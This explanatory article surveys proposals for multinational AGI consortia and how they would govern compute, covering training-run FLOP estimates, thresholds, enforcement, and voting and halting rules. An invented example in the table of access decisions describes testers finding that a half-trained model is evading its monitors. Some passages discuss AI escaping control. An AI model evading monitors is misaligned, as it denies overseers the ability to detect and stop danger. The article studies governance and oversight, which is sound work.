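# Proposals for multinational AGI consortia and how they would govern access to compute

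## What a multinational AI consortium is and what it would decide about compute

A multinational AI consortium is a body that several governments set up and oversee to develop advanced AI jointly. Most advocates have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* counts a system as AGI only if it also does the work more cheaply than human experts. The paper counts a project as international only if several governments both sponsor it and meaningfully oversee it, so a group of states that merely bought shares in a private laboratory would not qualify.

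No multinational AI consortium is training frontier models today. Proposed designs include a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced training, a public laboratory modelled on the European particle physics organisation CERN, and a joint venture of governments modelled on the satellite operator Intelsat. Any of them would need a great deal of compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI), and its founders would have to agree on who decides how that compute is used.

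### Training runs and the hardware they need

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT begins as a very large set of random numbers. In training, software repeatedly shows the model text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model at or beyond the current state of the art.

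Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. They estimate this by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the running time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A chip of that generation can perform roughly 3.1×10^14 operations per second, and large runs might reach a third of that speed. Over 95 days, that comes to about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, arrived at the same figure, also from hardware and training time.

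Runs have since grown more than twentyfold. The largest known one in Epoch AI's data is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have very probably gone unreported, because leading companies no longer publish the numbers. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of 2026, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the most likely example. This is one analyst's inference from the available hardware, but it fits the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and one year at that pace would take Grok 4's figure to 2.5×10^27. For late 2026, 10^27 FLOP is a fair round number for the frontier, though it could be off by a factor of two or three.

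A developer short of chips cannot make up for the shortage by training for longer. Epoch AI has calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because hardware and training methods improve so quickly that a rival who starts later would finish with a better model. The chips therefore have to work at the same time and constantly exchange results, so companies pack them into a few very large sites with fast connections. According to Transformer, a run of 10^27 FLOP requires 200,000 chips or more. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit). Epoch AI estimates that a site drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

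Few organisations can pay for this. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The firms that own compute are often not the ones that use it, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats owners and users as separate influences on the course of AI. Compute appeals to people who want to govern AI because whoever controls enough of it can decide who gets to attempt the next generation of models. Ideas and code spread easily, but a frontier training run needs a large, expensive, power-hungry building that has an owner and is located in a particular country.

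That control has limits, because much of the cost of a new model goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI has pointed out that a competitor who learns this from the leaders could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. Restricting compute is therefore better at keeping newcomers from the frontier than at keeping them from where the frontier was a year or two earlier. The growing number of large models also complicates any compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a run needs permission or is forbidden. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, and it projects about 30 by early 2027. A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 would have to deal with all of them.

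Training compute is also hard to measure from outside. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When it checked this method against models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An authority could not enforce a threshold with estimates that imprecise, so it would need the developers' own records or meters on the machines.

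### Five decisions inside the word "access"

Access to compute involves at least five decisions, though writers on the subject often treat it as one thing. The same people need not make all of them. The examples below are invented.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether anyone outside the consortium may carry out a run above the compute threshold | A company in Toronto applies to train a model with 2×10^27 FLOP, and an international board refuses. |
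| Programme selection | Which projects the consortium itself carries out or funds | A scientific council backs a model for designing proteins and turns down a new general-purpose assistant. |
| Allocation | How the consortium divides its compute among projects, members and outside users | The protein team gets a fifth of the year's chip-hours, and universities in the member states share a tenth. |
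| Access to finished models | Who may use a model, and who may hold its weights | Member governments receive the weights, while everyone else pays to use the model online. |
| Power to halt | Who may stop a run that is already under way | Testers find that a half-trained model is evading its monitors, and the director stops the run without waiting for a vote. |

A consortium that owns its data centres can make most of these decisions itself. Like a company, it can choose its projects, divide the chip-hours and switch off a run. To require non-members to get authorisation for their runs, or to order them to halt one, it needs the backing of national law or a treaty and a way to detect undeclared runs.

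Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats national regulation, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a treaty like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a US-led allied partnership as four distinct scenarios. One of Belfield's concerns is how governments could be sure that nobody is carrying out unsafe or secret frontier training runs. A joint laboratory would not give them that assurance, even if it managed its own computers well.

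Authorising training runs also controls less of the work than one might expect. In 2024 OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs for released models, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. The proportion may well differ at other companies and in other years. With a budget like this, a board that licensed only the largest runs would have no control over most of the spending, while an official who allocated chip-hours could hold back a project by giving it too few, even if no one had formally refused it.

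The power to halt training has its own row because some of a model's abilities become apparent only during training, after the board has given permission. Once a model is finished, a government with a copy of the weights can run it and train it further on its own hardware, which no allocation committee controls.

### How the idea entered public debate

Proposals for international AI research bodies are older than ChatGPT, but the version with exclusive control over the most advanced systems reached a wide readership in April 2023, when the Financial Times published an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) described an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would work on God-like AI. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and products could leave the island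 for the market only once they were provably safe. Hogarth used CERN as his precedent for moving dangerous research away from competing companies. In the table's terms, he combined a blanket refusal of authorisation with a very strict rule on finished models.

Five weeks later, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, raised a related possibility in the post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which is about systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways of doing it. Major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The post describes the joint project in half a sentence and doesn't cover its members, its voting rules or who would own its data centres.

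The three gave more detail about a separate body, an international authority modelled on the IAEA. It would oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three ran a company to which these rules would apply, and they argued in the same post against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. Their distinction between a joint project that builds the technology and an authority that polices others who build it has lasted.

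### One label, several aims

By the autumn of 2023, "CERN for AI" had become a common name for such ideas, and Darryl Wright tried to find out what it meant. He wrote his paper in four weeks while taking an AI governance course run by the training organisation BlueDot, so it has no institutional authority, but the problem he identified is real. Some of the proposals were vague, and it was unclear how they related to one another, whether they relied on the same mechanism, and even whether they aimed to make AI safer or more capable. Wright feared that the comparison would make people wrongly believe they knew how to build an institution for AI, simply because CERN works.

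His remedy was a mechanism mapping, which means setting out how an institution produces its results in its original setting and then checking, step by step, whether the same conditions hold in the new one. CERN exists for nuclear research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character", a phrase Wright quotes. A frontier model has immediate commercial and military uses, so states' reasons for sharing physics results may not apply to it.

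Proposals that invoke CERN can have conflicting aims. Hogarth invoked it for his island, which would take advanced AI away from the market and forbid it everywhere else. A European government that invokes CERN today may want a well-funded laboratory that helps its own companies catch up with American ones, which would add a competitor to the race Hogarth wanted to end. Somebody could support either plan and strongly oppose the other. Readers also can't infer the five decisions from the name, since a proposal can cite CERN as its model whether its laboratory would share results openly or keep them secret.

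### What exists at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, the nearest thing to a working example is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory launched four days ago. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it together with the European Commission. It starts with more than €1 billion, of which private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year from public computing centres (a GPU is the type of chip most AI runs on). The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the laboratory's legal body, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second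 quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

About 11,400 chips running continuously for a year would supply 100 million GPU-hours. If they are H100s, they would have under 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2. At 40% of their peak speed, they would supply about 1.4×10^26 FLOP a year, less than a third of what Grok 4's training required. Newer chips would raise that figure several times over, but the laboratory would still have to devote most of a year's compute to one training run to approach the present frontier. Its founders instead want open research beyond today's language models, on projects too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities.

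The project's launch seems to have slipped by eight months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that France, Germany and the Commission would launch a "European Frontier AI initiative" in late March. Its initials and sponsors match the project's, which suggests that they are the same venture.

Europe also has shared computing infrastructure that is not tied to a joint developer. The EU's network has 19 AI data centres, and in July 2026 the Commission offered €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 advanced chips each, as McNeil reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Firms will bid to build them under a tender that prescribes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The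 sites will therefore raise questions about how to allocate compute without making the EU a developer of AGI.

International authorisation remains a proposal. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), but their statement did not create such a body.

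## One institution with a monopoly on frontier training

Six months after Hogarth described his island, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out a similar idea in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They proposed a facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. An international treaty would create it, the member states would share its benefits, and training a large model anywhere else would be illegal.

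### The case against testing finished models

Many plans for regulating AI rely on auditors to test a model after a company has trained it, and on a regulator to decide whether the company may release it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this comes too late. A system may improve rapidly during training, so a dangerous model may already exist by the time auditors test it, and someone could steal it or lose control of it. Tests also miss some abilities, and some abilities of language models came to light only after millions of people had used the models. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that governments control the technology for biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer a weapon.

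Later evidence supports the claim that tests are weak. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the research and found that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's score. They also quote the British government's AI institute, which has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. This is a problem for MAGIC too, because its staff would have to rely on much the same tests to spot dangerous capabilities during training and abort the run. Checking during training would give them more time to react, but it would not make the tests more reliable.

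The authors conclude that because training needs constant oversight, all advanced development must move to one centralised facility and be banned everywhere else. This does not quite follow, because governments could in principle station inspectors, with the power to stop a run, at every organisation capable of training a leading model. The authors themselves cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to do so.

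A better argument for a single institution is competition, which the MAGIC proposal discusses as the "safety tax". Safer designs are likely to be slower to develop and less capable, while a company can make its system more attractive to customers by connecting it to the internet and giving it more compute. A company that halts a worrying run therefore falls behind rivals that continue, even if inspectors watch all of them. An institution without rivals can wait without falling behind. The strongest case for MAGIC is that someone must be able to stop a run before it finishes and must not be under pressure to let it continue.

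Company leaders have since moved some way towards this position. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in mid-2026 that independent testers should examine every model above a compute threshold, with legal authority to block releases. This would check only finished models. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in June 2026, proposing an international body that could slow frontier development when needed. That body would still have much less power than one that replaced the companies.

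### How the ban would work

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two limits, both measured in total training FLOP. Runs at or above the lower limit, the "Frontier Threshold", would require oversight by the host country, including close monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. Runs at or above the higher limit, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default. They propose that member states should prevent training above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC, which makes that the Horizon figure in practice. They give no number for the Frontier Threshold. "By default" allows for exceptions, but the paper has no procedure for granting one to anyone except MAGIC.

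Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity, would do most of the enforcement. Each member state would order the providers on its territory to prevent runs above the limit, and the members would verify one another's compliance. The authors argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. This argument is strongest for developers that rent their chips. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, so an order to the provider there would require the developer to police itself. A customer could also divide a project among several providers, none of which would see the whole run. Members would need inspectors or meters in the data centres and a way to combine records from different companies.

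The paper also proposes controls on hardware, on the grounds that cloud rules would not suffice in the long run, since any company with enough money can buy chips and build its own site. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also restrict exports of the chips, their blueprints and the equipment for making them, both to countries outside the treaty and to members that broke its terms. A state that wanted to train its own large model would then have to give up its supply of new chips or make them itself, though the controls would do little about chips it already had.

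In some versions, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that outsiders could use remotely while MAGIC monitored how much they used and for what. The ban would already let MAGIC's members keep others from running large projects, and the bank would add to that power by letting its managers decide which smaller projects got cheap or plentiful compute. The proposal appears in a footnote, which does not explain who could apply or how the managers would choose among applicants.

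### What a limit of 10^24 FLOP would catch now

When the paper appeared in October 2023, GPT-4 had already been trained with about 21 times as much compute as the paper's limit would allow. Grok 4 used 500 times the limit, and a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP is about 1,000 times the limit. OpenAI's GPT-4 cluster would have passed the limit in less than five days. Colossus 2, working at 40% of its peak speed, would pass it in about half an hour.

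Much smaller organisations would also break the law. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. That takes some 700,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The GPU-hours that members of the European Future AI Initiative plan to contribute would cover more than 140 such runs a year.

The models involved need not be large. Researchers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying its number of weights by the number of word fragments in its training text, then by six. Training a model with 14 billion weights on 12 trillion fragments comes to 10^24 FLOP. In compressed form, that model would fit on the graphics card of a good home computer.

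Existing laws are less strict about much larger runs. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26. Neither banned the runs themselves. MAGIC says its ban would leave narrow systems alone, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. That is true of small ones, but a FLOP limit applies regardless of a model's purpose, so it would also ban a large enough model for designing proteins.

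Adopting MAGIC today while confining the ban to the most advanced systems would require raising its limit by a factor of several hundred. The authors would instead lower the limit over time, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a common estimate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP in late 2023 corresponds to about 3.7×10^22 FLOP in late 2026. About 36 H100s could reach that in a month, and cloud companies have far too many customers of that size to examine each one closely. The authors concede that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. They therefore treat it as a temporary measure and propose flexible monitoring and a separate agency to see that developers follow the best safety techniques.

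The limit covers only training. The paper has no rule for models that already exist, so a company could keep running one it finished before the limit took effect.

### Inside the facility

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to find designs that are easier to understand and have clearer limits. Their first goal would be a provably safe model that matches existing abilities. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

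The effect of MAGIC's stopping rule depends on what counts as proof of safety. *Taking control*, a companion paper by Miotti and Wasil (2023), recommended MAGIC alongside a worldwide cap on training compute and a requirement for developers to show that risks stay below acceptable levels. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to show that they understood how a system reaches its conclusions, but acknowledged that nobody could yet do this and that broader risk assessments might have to serve instead. A strict reading of the rule would keep MAGIC at the level of GPT-4 for a long time, perhaps permanently, while a looser one would let it advance on roughly the evidence that companies already offer for their own models. The paper does not say who would choose between these readings.

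For security, the institution's computers would have no connection to outside networks. Staff would work in separate compartments under lifestyle monitoring, and anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Non-compete clauses would keep researchers from taking up similar work after they left. The proposal suggests a neutral location, possibly Singapore, because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large undertaking can keep its secrets. However, Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from inside that project.

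Governments that joined MAGIC would not necessarily see its research. The proposal favours broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, and findings would be vetted even before they were shared with scientists from member states. Members would at first get the output of specialised systems, such as new medicines, once MAGIC had checked that it was safe to release. General-purpose systems might follow much later, with their profits divided equitably. The proposal gives no formula for dividing the profits and no rule on whether a member could ever hold a model's weights.

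The paper's largest gap is who would govern MAGIC. It specifies no board or voting rule. It sets an order of work, from specialised systems to general ones, but provides no procedure for choosing between two projects that both fit that order, and no way to appeal a decision. These omissions would matter less in an ordinary laboratory, because a researcher whose project was rejected could take it to a competitor. Under MAGIC, no other institution in a member state could legally carry out a large training run.

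Hausenloy and colleagues also leave political feasibility aside, and they present MAGIC as one possible scenario, not the only solution. In the route they sketch, the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development would each impose a national moratorium, and these moratoria would become the basis of a treaty creating MAGIC. The countries with the most to lose would therefore have to act first, accepting a ban before the laboratory existed.

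### Later designs

Several later proposals add the institutions that MAGIC lacks, often by separating the people who build AI from those who enforce the rules. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published in 2024 by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines five bodies: a council to take the main political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory to do research, and some form of adjudication to settle disputes. A government could therefore contest a decision about its companies. By contrast, a treaty organisation outlined in a document on the Future of Life Institute's website (2024) would both impose a moratorium and coordinate AGI development, so it would have to judge its own compliance with the moratorium.

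Miotti's next plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024), written for the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. National laws would come first and are meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states. Only after that would humanity develop the science for powerful AI under human control. The second phase includes a joint laboratory, GUARD, and a separate commission and tribunal, which keeps authority over the rules outside the organisation that would most like to relax them. The 20-year bar also makes GUARD more modest than MAGIC, which could have moved on to powerful general systems as soon as its staff considered them safe.

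A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) has the most detailed rules for stopping work. It would gather most of the world's frontier compute, including the chips that run finished models, in a few monitored sites. MAGIC does not cover those chips. The IOCCR is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which six countries placed two war industries under a common High Authority. It would likewise have a strong executive that could act quickly. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliamentary body could dismiss them.

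A large enough minority of member states could vote to pause AI development against the executive's wishes, and a minority could also switch off computing sites remotely. The proposal suggests a threshold of around 30% for the off-switch as an illustration, though it leaves open a figure above half. The threshold is low so that a majority cannot shield a dangerous project. But if each member had one vote, 12 of 40 could also shut down a site and demand concessions for turning it back on. If votes were allocated by compute instead, the United States could probably do this alone, since American companies hold most of the world's supply.

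A state would lose access to the most advanced models for a minor violation, to all advanced models for a more serious one, and to part of its general computing supply for the gravest, with each step requiring a larger share of votes. Once conditions had stabilised, states would get compute back under quotas that better reflect population and need. The last resort is a missile strike on a data centre, which is why the plan would place the sites in remote areas. The proposal treats this as the ultimate check if somebody captures the IOCCR, but only a state with suitable missiles and the will to use them on a shared facility could apply it. Its proposer is openly unsure whether the overall strategy would do more good than harm.

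The Global Public Benefit AI Lab, which the Italian campaigner Rufo Guerreschi has promoted since at least December 2023, is closer to a business. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a consortium that participating states would manage democratically. AI companies would join as partners in return for a share of revenue and permanent access to the lab's technology, and private investors might get non-voting shares. The first seven states and companies to join would have temporary advantages in decision-making. The lab aims for global "leadership or co-leadership", and its partners could go on developing their own systems within limits, so it would not be a monopoly in MAGIC's sense. A sister body, the AI Safety Agency, would enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI.

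The rules for founding this organisation are more precise than the rules for running it. A constituent assembly would draft the treaty, with votes weighted mainly by population and GDP. According to the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates, a random draw would select another 5%, and the weight of GDP would fall to zero as literacy and internet access spread. If only one of the United States and China joined, its participation would remain suspended until the other joined. These rules do not determine how the finished lab would choose its projects or divide its chips.

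The lab's finances are harder to believe. It needs at least $15 billion to start, but in 2024 the project was looking for early investments of $50,000 to $300,000. Its promoters expect the amount needed to grow five to ten times a year unless much more efficient methods appear. At that rate, the lab would need $75 billion to $150 billion in the second year and $375 billion to $1.5 trillion in the third.

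### If nobody can build AGI safely

A more basic objection than these gaps is that the laboratory should not be exempt from the ban. It arose in online discussion of Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that does not mention the exemption that their policy paper gives MAGIC. The argument is that a cap is needed because no one knows how to build AGI safely, and that this applies equally to a company, an army or an international organisation. Guarding the site well would not make an AI that escaped control any less dangerous.

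The objection also puts the choice of threshold in doubt. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is known to be harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects, and it will be hard to justify stopping them. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, MAGIC should not exceed it either. Politically, a government can defend a universal ban, but it will struggle to persuade its voters that a technology is too dangerous for their country yet acceptable for a foreign laboratory.

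The MAGIC paper expects safety to come from different model designs, not from international control alone. Its examples are systems that imitate human reasoning step by step and systems that keep knowledge of the world separate from planning and action. The paper concedes that such designs cannot compete with today's methods when those get more compute, so nobody would persist with them in an open market. The exemption exists to give these designs a place to develop, and the stopping rule is supposed to keep that place from becoming another laboratory in the AI race.

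This would be a good answer if someone outside MAGIC enforced the stopping rule. Otherwise, the decision to stop rests with people whose careers and funding depend on continuing. The authors also acknowledge that the danger extends beyond the facility. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model and the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models in existence and make them much more powerful.

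Guerreschi's plan shows how an exemption might widen. Its promoters foresee that the member states might one day, after broad consultation, substantially relax their safety requirements on loss of control, or even release a superintelligence on purpose. They say this could happen because safety research has advanced or because of a growing risk that someone else will release a more dangerous system. The second reason is the same one that drives competitors to race, and a joint laboratory is supposed to end that race.

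Other designs address the objection with a second limit that also applies to the laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe two such designs, one from Cass-Beggs and colleagues and the other from a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*.

| Design | Only the joint laboratory may go above | Nobody may go above |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed limit; work stops if researchers cannot prove safety |
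| Bilge's draft treaty | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | A "tolerable" level of risk | An "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

Bilge's upper limit is slightly above the compute used to train GPT-4 and a twentieth of that used for Grok 4. His laboratory would study safety and could not legally repeat a 2025 frontier training run. This largely answers the objection that the laboratory would be licensed to take unknown risks, but it also removes much of the reason to call it an AGI project. The framework convention leaves open the possibility of larger runs, so it has to rely on someone's judgement of risk. For a body with a monopoly, a fixed ceiling that only an outside authority can raise seems safer, even if the number soon looks arbitrary.

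### One laboratory and the range of research

A monopoly might also slow the safety research that is meant to justify it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising and suppressing work on AI safety could be inefficient, and that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress. If MAGIC's leaders backed the wrong design, no one else could legally train a large model to show that another worked better.

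Under the MAGIC proposal, the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, so researchers would not all have to move to one place. Safety research would also continue outside MAGIC, including work on how a model's internal calculations produce its answers and on mathematical proofs of what a system cannot do. The compute bank could supply some of the machines for this research. Outsiders would still have trouble checking whether their results hold for the most powerful models, because only MAGIC would have those.

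The MAGIC proposal accepts that a network of laboratories would make security and control harder, with more sites to guard and more people who know the secrets. A network also weakens the proposal's original argument. If several laboratories with independent directions can operate safely under common supervision, a single facility is not essential, and the scheme depends instead on the ban and the supervisor's power to stop a training run. Competition could also return, since the laboratories would want the same chips and the credit for the first major result. Forethought prefers a joint venture to a single secure site, but still concludes that most of the benefit of an international project depends on a legal or de facto monopoly on AGI development. It adds a second condition, that the project must keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, which MAGIC's rules do not address.

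## A public research laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN's members pooled their money to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone, and other countries remained free to build their own. Most plans for a "CERN for AI" likewise don't include the worldwide ban that MAGIC depends on. They differ mainly on who would belong and whether the laboratory should build AGI at all.

### CERN's treaty, money and votes

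Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954, and by 2024 it had 23 member states. According to the British think tank Chatham House, each member sends two delegates to the governing Council, one for its government and one for its scientists. Each member has one vote, and the Council decides by simple majority. Contributions depend on the size of a country's economy, but Germany, which pays the most, still has only one vote. CERN takes only public money, which Hoos and Irgens, of the European research network CAIRNE, regard as protection against private interests. The treaty also gives CERN the legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, so it is less exposed to political pressure than a national laboratory. The Council can still take political decisions, and in March 2022 it suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine.

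Two main plans are named after CERN. One would bring the leading countries and companies into a single civilian project, and the other would give Europe its own laboratory.

### One civilian project for the leading countries and companies

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes that countries and companies pool their resources in one project that would gradually become the world's leading developer of advanced AI. He argues that expertise is too scattered today, because the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each work for one organisation, which may not be the one with the most capable model. With a long lead, the project, like MAGIC, could also slow down when its researchers found a problem. Brundage adds that it is only fair for everyone to share in the benefits of superhuman AI, since it would put everyone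 at risk.

The project would have four overlapping stages. The partners would first develop chips and data centres that meet the highest of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. During this stage, companies might share a site's power supply and guards while each kept its own chips. Next they would pool their safety research, attack one another's models to find weaknesses, and merge their policies for scaling up AI into one plan. They would wait until the third stage to combine compute, engineers and trade secrets to train systems well beyond human intelligence. In the last stage they would distribute the results, often as weaker versions of the best model. Brundage insists on this order because a partnership that began by pooling its most powerful methods would probably lose them to thieves.

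The partners could not scale up every company's design, so they would have to choose one for the most capable system. Brundage concedes that this choice "will not be trivial" and suggests using the safety criteria agreed in the previous stage. He does not say who would apply those criteria. This would matter a great deal to the companies, because those whose designs were rejected would be putting their compute and engineers into a competitor's system.

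Brundage gives more thought to spreading power over the finished technology. In his view, one project can hold the capabilities while many people control them. The most important decisions would need approval from a wide range of parties, much as amendments to the US constitution need ratification by the states. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to take, for example whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for the next level of capability. He also worries that a country or company with its own secret project might use its vote to delay the shared one. He therefore suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no rival laboratory to protect but would probably depend on the project's staff for technical advice.

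Members would commit their compute in small steps. One company might contribute 1% of its chips, a second might match it, and the first might then increase its contribution to 3%. Their commitments could also be conditional, taking effect only once enough others had signed. The project would control only the compute its members had handed over, so each company would continue to allocate nearly all of its own for a long time.

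Unlike MAGIC, the project would not begin with authority over outsiders. Brundage expects that some countries might stay out and legally continue their own frontier work, while members monitored them through surveillance and espionage. If the project missed its safety targets, it could pause only for as long as its lead over those outsiders allowed. He accepts this limit and thinks a pause would still be easier than it is now. That advantage depends on the project getting far enough ahead, so the safety argument for the project is weakest in its early years, when most compute would still be elsewhere.

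Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made similar suggestions in interviews, in much less detail. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety research. By 2025 he was calling for a "CERN for AGI", in which countries would work together at the frontier to make AGI as safe as possible. He would pair it with an inspectorate like the IAEA and a body through which many countries could decide how to use the technology. Some supporters of an inspectorate regard the laboratory as a diversion, as in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Hassabis's two proposals are quite different, since an AGI laboratory has to build its own models while a safety laboratory can study other people's. In these remarks he gives no rule for choosing either laboratory's projects.

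Chatham House considers a laboratory of the first kind, which would coordinate international safety research and produce things that companies have little commercial reason to supply, such as tests of a model's robustness, auditing tools and data for detecting harmful biases. It would need its own data centres and access to the companies' best models and the data used to train them. The companies would have to agree to this access unless a law compelled them to give it. They might well hesitate, because outside researchers may need to copy a model to test it, and the copy could leak.

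This dependence would give companies some influence over the choice of projects, whatever the formal rules were, because researchers cannot study models that the companies withhold. Researchers might also prefer to stay at the companies, close to the most capable systems. Chatham House offers CERN's Council as a template for resisting capture by industry and suggests consulting a representative sample of humanity on what safety research should cover, but it proposes no procedure for choosing the laboratory's research. A Council vote could protect the laboratory from a company trying to buy influence, but it would do little if a company refused access to its models.

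### One programme in the European blueprint

The European plan has fewer members and much more detailed rules. It comes from two reports by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a competitive European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) set out how to run it. The laboratory would develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and apply it to neglected social problems. AGI is not its stated goal, but the authors want an institution that could one day advance the world's most capable systems.

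About €25 billion of the budget would go to data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues calculate that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with roughly five times the capacity of an H100. At that price, €25 billion would buy the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, the same capacity as Colossus 2 has today. The laboratory could have attempted a 2026 frontier training run, then, if it put most of the chips in one place. Juijn and colleagues allow for one to five compute sites.

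The blueprint's working methods draw on those of ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA hires unusually independent programme directors and gives each of them an ambitious problem, a budget and a deadline. For example, a computer scientist in Tallinn might propose to run a programme to build an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids.

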